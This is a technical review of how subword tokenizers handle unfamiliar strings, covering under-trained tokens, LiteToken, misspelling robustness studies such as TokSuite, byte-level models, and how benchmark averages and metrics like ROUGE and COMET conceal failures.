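P(mark | She saw the) = P(_mark | She saw the) · N(She saw the mark) / N(She saw the)

The numerator removes the cases in which "mark" continues into a longer word. The denominator accounts for our already knowing that "the" did not continue into a longer word, such as "theory". With made-up values of 0.02 for the token, 0.7 for the numerator and 0.98 for the denominator, the probability of "mark" is 0.0143 instead of 0.02. A tokenizer with an end-of-word symbol, like the one in the four-word example, doesn't normally need this correction, because er· can only end a word.

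Pimentel and Meister repeated earlier studies that used word probabilities to predict how long people take to read each word. They tested 11 models on four English datasets, and the correction changed the probabilities' predictive power by less than 8% in every case. Few of the individual changes were statistically significant, but the improvement across all models was significant on each dataset. The conclusions of the earlier studies did not change. The error could matter more for a detector that compares individual words, since it is largest for words that often continue into longer ones.

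### Under-trained tokens

A word can have its own vocabulary entry and still be unfamiliar to the model. One of Sennrich and colleagues' translation systems had entries for the 500,000 most frequent words and spelled rarer words in pieces. Its translations got steadily worse as the words became rarer, down to words that occurred only twice in the training data. They improved for even rarer words, because the system had seen their pieces much more often.

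Byte-pair encoding can create vocabulary entries that the model never sees in training. In the four-word example, "lo" is in the vocabulary, but every "lo" in the encoded words became part of "low", so a model trained on those words never receives the token. If a user then types "lot", the tokenizer produces lo t ·, and the model has to process a token it has learned nothing about, even though the unknown count is still zero. Sennrich and colleagues mentioned this problem in a footnote, with "safeguar" as an example, and suggested undoing the merges that create such tokens.

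Land and Bartolo call tokens that almost never appeared in a model's training data "under-trained". Some are merge residues, and others arise because the tokenizer and the model were trained on different texts. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer contains fragments of usernames, and one of its tokens, "SolidGoldMagikarp" with a leading space, is under-trained in two other models that reuse the tokenizer. Even a single document can produce such tokens. Several long tokens in StarCoder2 come from one file that repeats a string of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be.

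Land and Bartolo's counts support the second explanation. They confirmed 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same data, but 178 in OLMo, which reused that tokenizer with different training data. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced under-trained tokens with unrelated text and then could not distinguish the input from their own wrong output, or else repeated themselves.

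Land and Bartolo find such tokens by looking at the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Training updates a token's input embedding only when the token occurs, except that a common setting called weight decay gradually shrinks the numbers towards zero. An input embedding close to zero is therefore a sign of an under-trained token.

Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and then this test doesn't work. In the output, training keeps lowering the probability of tokens that are not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct all receive similar updates, so their embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo take the average embedding u of some tokens known to be unused and calculate, for each token i with embedding Eᵢ,

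distance(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

The smaller the distance, the more likely the token is to be under-trained. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would lead a model to output almost any normal token. They count a token as confirmed as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. For OLMo, they also tested the rest of the vocabulary, and 175 of the 191 confirmed tokens were in the most suspicious 2%.

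Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary in the 2024 models tested. The check is deliberately strict, and some tokens that pass it still cause errors in other prompts.

Near-zero embeddings can partly undo the benefit of a lossless tokenizer. If two tokens have input embeddings close to zero, the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for both, much as if both were UNK. But anyone with access to the model's weights can list these tokens in advance and scan incoming text for them. They can't make such a list for new medicine names, because the pieces of those names may all be well trained.

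### What LiteToken removes

Sun and colleagues developed a way to remove merge residues from an existing tokenizer without retraining the model. They first compare how often a token occurs in encoded text with how often it disappears into a larger token. If F₁ is the number of times the token itself occurs, and F₂ is the number of occurrences of all tokens built from it, the ratio is

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

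In the four-word example, "lo" never occurs by itself and "low" occurs twice, so R is 0/(0 + 2) = 0 for "lo". R is 1 for "low" because no later merge absorbs it.

A low ratio is not enough to identify a residue, because useful prefixes such as "re" also have one. Sun and colleagues therefore measure how varied the neighbouring tokens are, using entropy, and take the lower of the values for the left and right sides. Many different tokens can follow "re", but "includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings, so LiteToken removes "includ" and keeps "re". (The paper is inconsistent about the cut-off for R, which it gives as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another for the same tokenizers.)

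When a removed token appears, LiteToken undoes its merges and then recombines the pieces with the merges that remain. For example, the original tokenizer split "corruptions" into "cor" and "ruptions". LiteToken breaks up "ruptions" and ends up with "corruption" and "s".

In six tokenizers, including those of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and recent GPT models, the method marked between 4% and 10% of the tokens in basic Latin characters as residues, far more than Land and Bartolo's estimate of severely under-trained tokens. For Llama 3, it marked 7,966 tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens of all kinds in the 8-billion-parameter version. Most residues are therefore probably rare in the training data but not absent.

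Removing them made little difference to ordinary text. On sentences containing at least one residue, the two tokenizers' perplexities differed by at most about 0.5 (9.4 and 9.9 for Qwen3-8B), although they are not strictly comparable because the number of tokens also changes. On a standard reading test, the F-score fell from 0.833 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.806 to 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Sun and colleagues also tested 10,000 questions with deliberate misspellings, each chosen to produce a residue. "Asssembly", for instance, becomes "ass" and "sembly".

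| Model and tokenizer | F-score with misspellings | Drop from clean questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 79.66 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3-8B, LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 83.12 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-32B, LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29 |

The drops in score overstate LiteToken's benefit. If they are in percentage points, Qwen3-8B scored about 81.4 on clean questions with the original tokenizer and 81.0 with LiteToken, so nearly half of the apparent gain in robustness comes from a lower starting score. On misspelled questions, LiteToken raised the smaller model's score by 0.5 points and the larger model's by 0.2, in a test designed to contain the tokens that LiteToken removes.

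LiteToken also keeps some of the most troublesome tokens. If a username has become its own token and no later merge absorbs it, its ratio is 1 however rarely it occurs, so only checking the embeddings or the model's behaviour will find it.

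## What experiments show about unfamiliar strings in subword models

A subword model can process an unfamiliar string incorrectly even when its input preserves every letter. How likely this is depends on what is new about the string, and three cases are easy to confuse.

| What is new | Example | Text | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The division into tokens | "doctor" as d, o, c, t, o, r | Familiar | Familiar |
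| The spelling | "doctro" as doct, ro | New | Familiar |
| The name or the meaning | "Zorvaquil", or "harbour" as the brand name of a new medicine | New or familiar | New |

"Doctro" is a misspelling of "doctor", and a model succeeds if it recovers that word. "Zorvaquil" is a new name with no known word to recover, so the model has only the context and any clues in the subword pieces. Most of the experiments below test misspellings and unusual ways of splitting words, and good results on those are weak evidence about how models handle new names.

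### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

Because a tokenizer always produces the canonical segmentation, a model rarely meets any other. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, bypassed the tokenizer and gave three models ordinary test questions in other segmentations. One version cut the text at random into pieces finer than the canonical ones, and another spelled it out in single characters. The text itself stayed the same, so any change in accuracy came from the segmentation. These are the average shares of their normal scores that the models kept across 20 benchmarks:

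| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The models with the best normal scores also kept the most, and finer pieces generally did more damage than coarser ones.

The retention percentages are somewhat inflated because they include correct guesses. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 85.4% with normal input to 36.4% with single characters. That counts as 43% retention, but guessing alone would score about 25%. Of its 60.4 points above guessing, OLMo-2 kept 11.4, or 19%. On Winogrande, a test with two options, Qwen's 43.0% with single characters counts as 93% retention, but its 46.0% with normal input was already below the 50% expected from guessing.

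The averages also combine very different results. With single characters, Qwen lost nothing on DROP, a reading comprehension test, but lost 26.6 points on the Winograd test, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to.

Sometimes a model does better with an unusual segmentation. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991, 3. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as 8, 492, 079, 913, accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting programs into single characters raised accuracy at describing what they do from 68.6% to 82.9%. An ordinary benchmark would report only the 36.5% and would not show that regrouping the digits removes more than half of the errors.

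### Fluent answers to garbled input

All three models in the table were instruction-tuned, or trained on requests paired with good responses. Before this training, a model has only learned to continue text and is called a base model.

Base versions of OLMo-2 and Llama produced near-gibberish when requests were split into single characters. At most 31.7% of their words were among the 10,000 most common English words. The replies could still be on topic, though. When one request mentioned having guests at home and asked for a recipe, the base model wrote about "haviin gauests at your hoome".

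Zheng and colleagues tested models saved at successive stages of training and found that most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning. To find out why, they fine-tuned a small Llama model and varied the procedure. After normal fine-tuning, 78.6% of its words were on the list of common words. The share was only 7.0% when no marker separated the request from the response, and 18.1% when the markers stayed but the "request" and "response" were two halves of one continuous text. The plain words "Question" and "Answer" worked well as markers. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate piece of writing, which need not imitate the request.

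Two smaller tests support this explanation. In the first, Llama-3.1 8B repeated words split into unusual tokens about equally well before and after tuning (90.8% and 92.0%). In the second, it was shown a misspelled word next to a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. It scored 48.2% before tuning and 55.8% after, where guessing gives 50%. Both versions can thus identify the word but cannot distinguish an unusual split from a spelling mistake. The base model continues with similar mistakes, whereas the tuned model answers in clean prose.

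Instruction tuning makes the failure harder to notice. The base model's output is visibly wrong, and tuning removes most of the visible signs but not all of the errors. The tuned OLMo-2 still loses 38% of its score on single characters. Zheng and colleagues also cite separate work in which unusual segmentations triggered unsafe answers.

### How the network rebuilds words

A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the hidden states come to represent whole words when each token is a single character.

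They compared the hidden state at each character with the embedding of every vocabulary entry and kept the five closest matches. The recovery score of a layer is then

recovery = (distinct original tokens found among the matches) / (distinct original tokens in the text)

If the canonical segmentation of a question has five different tokens and four of them turn up, the score is 80%. These are the best scores in any layer on ARC-Easy, with the effect of single characters on accuracy:

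| Model | Normal accuracy | Change with single characters | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen recovers fewer tokens than Llama but loses far less accuracy, so a model's highest recovery score doesn't predict how much accuracy it will lose. Yang and colleagues point to when the tokens are recovered. Llama recovers only about a quarter of them in its early layers and most of the others much later, when they seem to be of little use.

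Within a model family, larger models recover more tokens early and lose less accuracy. On the same questions, Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 percentage points. The differences between families remain unexplained. Mistral 7B had a recovery pattern broadly similar to Qwen 7B's, but its accuracy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about what guessing would give.

Finding a word in the hidden states does not prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues also removed it. Let h be the hidden state at one of a word's characters and w the direction that stands for the original token, as a vector of length 1. They replaced h with

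h − (h · w) w

which leaves nothing of h in the direction of w. When they did this from an early layer onwards, accuracy fell substantially in all three models. When they started in a late layer, it hardly changed. Part of this contrast may be due to the design, because an early start disturbs more layers. The paper also reports no comparison with removing an unrelated direction, which would show how much harm comes from disturbing the network at all.

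Yang and colleagues also intervened on attention, the operation that moves information between positions in the text. When they stopped the characters of each original token from exchanging information in the first five layers, recovery scores fell for every model on every dataset.

In one example, they blocked the exchange of information only among the letters of "France" in "What is the capital of France?" The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, while "Rome" got 0.17, "Berlin" 0.12 and "Madrid" 0.07. The model still treated the question as one about a country's capital, but it largely failed to identify which country. It behaved much as if a front end had replaced "France" with the class COUNTRY, even though it had received all six letters.

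A model can therefore produce the effect of a coarse mapping even when its tokenizer is lossless. In this example the drop in confidence would reveal the failure, but this is only one case, in which researchers caused the damage deliberately, and a naturally occurring failure might look different.

Word recovery is also more limited for a new name than for "France". The vocabulary has no entry for Zorvaquil, so the network can at best recover "Zor", "va" and "quil" from the single letters. It must still derive their combined meaning.

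### Misspellings and the choice of tokenizer

Comparing existing models shows little about tokenizers, because the models also differ in size and training data. *TokSuite* removes most of these differences. Its 14 models have the same architecture, about a billion parameters each, and the same source of training text, but each uses a different well-known tokenizer. Tokens that occur in several vocabularies start with the same embedding.

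The main test consists of 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The number of days in a week is", in five languages. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each question. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on clean questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on clean questions

A model that falls from 90% to 81% has a relative drop of 0.10. The table gives the drops for six of the tokenizers. "Spelling" covers mistakes such as a wrong vowel, and "typos" are typing errors such as "doctro".

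| Tokenizer | English spelling | Turkish spelling | English typos | Turkish typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Tekken | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

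Misspellings do more damage in Turkish than in English. Turkish builds long words from stems and endings, so one error can shift several token boundaries. If somebody types "gün sayısı" (number of days) as "güns ayısı", several tokenizers produce pieces such as gün, s, ay and ısı.

A misspelling can also improve token boundaries. Gemma-2's tokenizer splits the correct Turkish word "saatteki" into sa, atte and ki, which breaks up the stem "saat" (hour), but it splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into saat, de and ki, the word's meaningful parts.

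TokenMonster, the most robust tokenizer on average, has only 32,000 entries, all learned from English text. *TokSuite* suggests that TokenMonster does well because it tends to give a word the same tokens wherever it appears, while Gemma-2, for example, has separate tokens for several versions of "hello" that differ in capitals or a leading space.

Small differences in the table mean little. The English set has 42 types of alteration with an average of 28 questions each, so one answer can move the accuracy for a type by more than three percentage points. Results also varied between three models with the Llama tokenizer and different random starting values, which had average drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27 over all types of alteration. Thirteen of the 14 tokenizers fall between 0.22 and 0.27, so much of their ranking could be due to chance. Only TokenMonster, at 0.17, is clearly outside that range.

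Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal these differences because their text contains too few errors. If one question in fifty has a misspelling, a relative drop of 0.14 on those questions lowers an overall accuracy of 95% by 0.27 percentage points. On standard reasoning tests, the models with large vocabularies tended to do best, and TokenMonster was slightly behind.

### Errors that leave no trace in the tokens

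Changing "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is" makes six of the 14 models fail. Both "week" and "weak" are common words with their own tokens, so counting unknown tokens, counting split words, or checking a list of under-trained tokens would not flag the changed prompt.

It is debatable whether the tokenizer is to blame. It did not split any word into pieces, and "weak" has a good embedding even though it is the wrong word. But the two words have separate token numbers, which do not directly indicate that the words differ by one letter, so the model has to learn their spelling from other text. A byte-level model receives the three letters that the words share.

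A monitor that counts unknown tokens can flag a correctly spelled question and pass a misspelled one. For example, multilingual BERT's tokenizer turns the correct Turkish word "ineğin" ("cow's") into an unknown token but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two known pieces.

Multiple-choice questions can also hide the fact that a string is missing. In one altered question, a flag replaces the word "Japan" in "The capital of Japan is". Multilingual BERT and XGLM receive an unknown token for the flag, so their input no longer identifies the country. But the options are Tokyo, Kyoto, Osaka and Hiroshima, and a model can pick the capital from those without using the question.

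Across all questions with emoji, these two models had relative drops of 0.29 and 0.33. ByT5, which receives every byte of an emoji, had a drop of 0.32. The test therefore gives similar scores to models that never received the symbol and one that received it but couldn't use it.

### Byte-level models

In *TokSuite*, ByT5's tokenizer has the smallest performance drop on English spelling. On noise such as typing errors in the other languages, it ties with TokenMonster and BLOOM for the smallest drop, 0.18, but on English typos it does slightly worse than average. Its advantage is clearest in Turkish, where subword boundaries move the most.

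The comparison isn't quite even, because every model trained on the same number of tokens and a byte-level tokenizer needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word. The ByT5 model therefore trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the Llama model on 452. The ByT5 model answered 90% of the clean English questions correctly, and the Llama model answered all of them. Applying their drops on English spelling to these figures, they would get about 85% and 86% of the misspelled questions right. The relative drop makes ByT5 look much more robust, but a user who makes spelling mistakes would hardly notice a difference.

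The measure is even more misleading for a method that converts a subword model's predictions into probabilities for single bytes. Applied to Gemma-2, the method lowered the average relative drop in accuracy from 0.26 to 0.17, but it also lowered accuracy on clean questions from 86% to 65%. These figures imply that accuracy on altered questions fell from about 64% to about 54%, so the model probably answers fewer of them correctly with the method, even though the smaller drop makes it look more robust.

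Newer byte-level models have not repeated ByT5's result. The Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo both group bytes into longer units inside the network. *TokSuite* compares them with models that other developers had already released, most of which use subwords:

| Model | Clean English accuracy | Drop, English spelling and grammar | Drop, English noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer 1B | 97% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
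| Bolmo 1B | 65% | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bolmo 7B | 90% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Average of 20 released models | 95% | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The average includes the Byte Latent Transformer but not Bolmo. The table shows that reading bytes doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with misspellings. Because these models differ in training as well as tokenization, the table can't establish that grouping bytes is harmful. *TokSuite* suggests that a model that learns how to group bytes may develop much the same weaknesses as one with a subword tokenizer.

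### Split words and rare names

In the prescription example, a wrong reading matters most for names, which are also the least studied. The closest evidence comes from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models make more mistakes on texts whose words the tokenizer splits badly. The study used four models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven tasks, including geography questions, arithmetic problems and programming.

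They gave each split word a penalty, and each unsplit word a penalty of zero. They tried four formulas:

- how unusual the embeddings of the pieces are compared with the rest of the vocabulary
- how closely the pieces resemble under-trained tokens
- how far apart the embeddings of neighbouring pieces are
- how poorly the model predicts the pieces from the text before them

The last of these, the contextual penalty, worked best. For a word w that the tokenizer splits into k pieces,

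penalty(w) = (weight / k) · Σ (1 − P(pieceᵢ | earlier text))

The weight is 2 for common nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and 1 for everything else. Suppose the three pieces of a word have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Subtracting each from 1 and adding the results gives 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.4, so the penalty is 0.93 for a common noun and 0.47 for a name. Halving the penalty for names may suit ordinary text, but it would be a poor choice for checking prescriptions.

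Pawar and colleagues then compared the penalties of inputs that a model got right with those of inputs it got wrong. When they scored each text by its highest penalty, the inputs the model got wrong had significantly higher scores in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. By chance we would expect one or two. But counting the tokens in each text also gave a significant result in 12 combinations, presumably because long questions are harder. Without the extra weight for nouns and verbs, the highest penalty gave a significant result in 14 combinations instead of 17. For Llama on a test of whether one sentence implies another, several of the other penalties were lower for the inputs it got wrong.

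### Could rarity explain the correlation?

Tokenizers split rare words more often than common ones, and models perform worse on rare words because they were trained on fewer examples of them. Rarity could therefore produce the correlation between splitting and poor performance even if splitting did no harm.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a test has 500 questions about common words and 500 about rare words, and the tokenizer splits 10% of the common words and 80% of the rare ones. The model correctly answers 90% of the questions about common words and 60% of those about rare words, whether or not the word is split.

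| | Common | Rare | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word split | 50 | 400 | 45 + 240 = 285 | 63.3% |
| Word not split | 450 | 100 | 405 + 60 = 465 | 84.5% |

Accuracy is 21 points lower on the questions with split words, although splitting makes no difference to any of them. Pawar and colleagues did not control for how common each word was. The contextual penalty makes this problem worse, because a model usually gives rare words a low probability. Pawar and colleagues describe their result as a correlation and bad tokenization as a weak cause.

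Rarity could explain the results on two of their geography questions. Phi's tokenizer splits "Helsinki" into three pieces and Mistral's splits it into four, yet both models correctly place the city in Finland. All four models misplace the Raysko Praskalo waterfall, which is in Bulgaria, putting it in Slovenia, Russia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. The tokenizers split this name too, but the waterfall probably also appears far less often than Helsinki in the models' training data.

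These wrong answers are all plausible because each is a country where people speak a Slavic language. The models seem to have inferred something from the form of the name, but as with the damaged "France", they gave the right kind of answer without identifying the thing named. On a large geography test, such an error is one among many, and nothing in it indicates that the name was unfamiliar.

The contextual penalty also helps little here. A name has a weight of 1, so its penalty cannot exceed 1. Phi's highest penalty for the question is 1.72, so it presumably comes from "waterfall", a common noun that Phi's tokenizer also splits.

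A better test would hold rarity constant, either by comparing split and unsplit words that occur equally often in the training data or by giving a model the same name split in different ways. Zheng and colleagues took the second approach with whole questions. When they cut the words into random pieces, Qwen lost only 6.6% of its score on average. This suggests that splitting alone does little harm to a good model, although OLMo-2 lost 26.9%. Both figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary splits, which the models have seen in training.

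None of these experiments tests a familiar word with a new meaning, such as "harbour" as the name of a medicine. The tokenizer might not split "harbour", so the word's penalty could be zero under all four formulas. In that case, splitting could not explain the mistake if a model took the medicine for a place where ships dock.

### How much the tokenizer is to blame

*TokSuite* concludes that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size or amount of training. The strongest support comes from styled letters, such as full-width or circled ones. They cause an average relative drop in performance of 0.53, but only 0.11 with XGLM's tokenizer, which converts most of them to ordinary letters first. This lossy mapping clearly helps, but it leaves the model unable to reproduce the original characters. Llama's gain in arithmetic from regrouping digits is even cleaner evidence of the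 tokenizer's effect, because only the segmentation changed.

For misspellings in English, the conclusion is much less convincing. All the models below use the Llama 3 tokenizer:

| Model | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Styled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokSuite's version, 300 million parameters | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| TokSuite's version, 1 billion | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| TokSuite's version, 7 billion | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
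| Meta's Llama-3.2 1B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Meta's Llama-3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The drop on spelling and grammar is almost two thirds smaller in the largest of the three controlled models than in the smallest. Meta's 1B model, which has had much more training than the controlled model of the same size, has a drop a third as large. The overall averages for the controlled models, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, show little of this improvement because other alterations, such as styled letters, are just as difficult for the larger models.

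The tokenizer therefore seems to determine how hard a misspelling is to read, while the model's size and training determine whether it can read it. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that larger models in a family recover words earlier. Failures on rare names are at least as likely to come from missing knowledge as from how the name is split, and a different tokenizer would not supply that knowledge.

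The strongest models in these studies are Qwen3 base models with up to 30 billion parameters, well below the leading systems of 2026. Spelling and grammar errors in English questions made almost no difference to the four largest, which had relative drops between −0.06 and 0.03. But the questions are very easy, and a model can often answer them from the intact words. In the 2026 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, swapped letters lowered newer models' accuracy on reasoning questions. An attacker who chooses the worst possible edit, as in the 2019 tests of BERT, can also do far more damage than accidental spelling and grammar errors.

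## How test sets and averages conceal failures, and checks that reveal them

An average over a test set weights each kind of input by how often it occurs there. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions in which every string is familiar and 40% of those that contain an unfamiliar one. If a share s of the questions contains an unfamiliar string, then

average accuracy = (1 − s) · 90% + s · 40%

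When s is 2%, the average is 89%. If a hospital then uses the model on a ward where new medicines appear in 20% of the questions, the average drops to 80%, although the model has not changed.

Scoring the unfamiliar questions separately would expose the 40%, but a test of 1,000 questions contains only 20 of them. The usual 95% margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n questions is

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

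The margin of error here is about 21 points, so the true accuracy could be as low as 19% or as high as 61%. Cutting the margin to 5 points takes about 370 unfamiliar questions, which would require a random sample of more than 18,000 questions. Collecting unfamiliar questions separately takes less work. The accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar questions can then be weighted by the share of each expected in use.

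Dilution hides repairs as well as failures. If a developer raises accuracy on unfamiliar strings from 40% to 70%, the average on the original test rises 0.6 points. The margin of error on that average is about 2 points, so the developer may well conclude the repair did nothing.

*Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (2024) reports how much of the text in scientific abstracts becomes unknown tokens under an English-only vocabulary. In 14 languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, unknown tokens made up more than 60% of the input. A model has to represent such an abstract by whatever is left, often a few numbers and names. The 14 languages account for 973,000 abstracts but only 3.3% of the sample, so even if the model failed on all of them, its average score over the whole sample would fall by at most 3.3 points out of 100.

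### Tests limited to familiar answers

Test designers sometimes remove unfamiliar strings before averaging scores. LAMA, a test of factual knowledge introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), gives a model a sentence with a gap, such as "The capital of France is ___", and ranks the correct word against a fixed list of candidates. The answer must be a single token. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) explains that this keeps the method of generating longer answers from affecting the result.

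That is a sensible reason, but the rule removes a lot. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, calculated how many LAMA questions a tester must discard for two models because the answer has more than one token:

| Type of fact | XLM-RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Continent of a place | 74.5% | 80.2% |
| Capital of a place | 45.8% | 89.8% |
| Instrument a musician plays | 58.7% | 100% |
| Mean over all types | 31.7% | 62.9% |

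To compare several models, testers keep only the answers that are single tokens in all of them, so adding a model can only shrink the test. Which answers remain depends partly on arbitrary details of the tokenizer. For example, one version of BERT splits "Togo" into two tokens, while another, which lower-cases its input, has a single token for "togo".

LAMA's single-token rule affects medical names most. *Rewire-then-Probe* (2021) built a similar test from a medical database and found that only 2.6% of the names in it were single tokens. A tester following LAMA's rule would have to discard the rest and keep the names least like Zorvaquil.

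*X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) restored answers longer than one token. On its English facts, multilingual BERT got 22.4% right when the answer was a single token, 5.6% when it was longer, and 13.6% overall. Earlier work had reported 31.1% for the English BERT on LAMA, but that test used different facts and limited the answers to words that several models had in common.

Missing knowledge explains only part of the drop. BERT fills a fixed number of gaps without being given the number of tokens in the answer. Jiang and colleagues tried several lengths and kept the answer with the highest model confidence. Giving BERT the correct length raised accuracy by a relative 75% on average across languages. A more elaborate way of generating answers doubled English accuracy on longer answers, to 11.1%, but cut accuracy on single-token answers to 9.3%. The single-token test had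 therefore hidden two problems, facts missing from the model and names it couldn't produce, either of which leaves a user without the name they need.

Wiland and colleagues allow answers of any length by giving the model complete sentences, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu", and checking whether the true one gets the highest probability. But a model that ranks the Kampala sentence first may still be unable to produce the name on its own. They also preferred well-known people and places when choosing their facts, which makes the test less informative about rare names.

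Studies of human reading exclude even more. Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing*, tested how well language models' word probabilities predict the time people spend on each word. Following an earlier study, they removed words with no frequency estimate, words with non-alphabetic characters, and every word that came directly after one of these. All of "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg" would be removed. Their statistical model uses word frequency as an input, so they could hardly have kept words without an estimate, but the results apply only to familiar words that follow other familiar words.

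A test can also look more unfamiliar than it is. *UNKs Everywhere* looked at languages whose scripts were not in multilingual BERT's pretraining data, and found that the frequent tokens already in the model's vocabulary were often names in Latin letters. A model may recognise these names from English text, and so do well at finding names in a language it cannot otherwise process.

### Scoring tools that discard text

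Many evaluations use a program to compare a model's output with a reference text that a person wrote or approved. This program has its own tokenizer, which can discard text that the model handled well.

ROUGE, a standard score for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences two texts share. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) used it to score emergency warnings in five languages. The default tokenizer of a common ROUGE package keeps only Latin letters and digits, so it would have kept only about 2% of the tokens in the Bulgarian references and 5% in the Greek ones, nearly all of them numbers and foreign names. The researchers replaced the tokenizer before scoring.

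Suppose a Bulgarian reference tells people to leave the building and call 112, but the model's warning tells them to stay inside and call 112. If the tokenizer drops Cyrillic letters, only "112" remains of each text, and the model gets a perfect score. More often the score is near zero, as *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns, which at least prompts somebody to look for the cause.

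Milder mismatches are harder to notice. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of summaries in several groups of languages. For languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, where a single word form can express several grammatical features, a version of ROUGE had a correlation of −0.23 with the human judgements, so better summaries tended to score slightly worse. A different tokenizer raised the correlation to 0.08. For BLEU, reducing every word to its dictionary form raised the correlation from −0.10 to 0.40. This reduction is also a coarse mapping, and it helped because the word endings it discards had been causing false mismatches. In languages that build long words from many pieces, changing the tokenizer lowered the correlation.

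Even with a suitable tokenizer, an overlap score doesn't measure quality. Gonella and colleagues asked a native speaker to choose the best of three Bulgarian warnings for each of 50 events. With one version of the prompt, the annotator rejected all three warnings for 13 events because of errors in the text, including unfinished sentences. With the other version, the annotator found an acceptable warning for every event. The two versions had nearly identical ROUGE scores, 0.283 and 0.281 at the most cautious setting, and the other automatic scores didn't distinguish them either. Only one annotator judged the warnings, though errors like unfinished sentences leave little room for disagreement.

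### A learned metric and an unfamiliar script

Learned metrics are neural networks trained to imitate human ratings. COMET, the most widely used for translation, compares a translation with the source and a reference. Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, tested what happens when only the script changes. They took 1,400 rated translations from English into each of five Indian languages and used a program to rewrite the translations and references in Latin letters.

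One Malayalam translation, which human annotators had given full marks, scored 94.4 in Malayalam script and 56.2 in Latin letters. The table gives the averages and the rank correlation between COMET and the human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation).

| Language | COMET, own script | COMET, Latin | Correlation, own script | Correlation, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 85.7 | 70.6 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
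| Tamil | 84.9 | 77.7 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Malayalam | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Marathi | 71.9 | 72.9 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Hindi | 71.8 | 68.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

For Marathi, the average score rose by a point while the correlation fell by almost half, so anyone who looked only at the average would have seen a small improvement. The score of one translation that annotators had rated 0 out of 25 rose from 36.6 to 62.7. Salvin and Hingmire attribute this to the Latin spelling, which merges some marks that Marathi distinguishes and so makes a bad translation look more like the reference.

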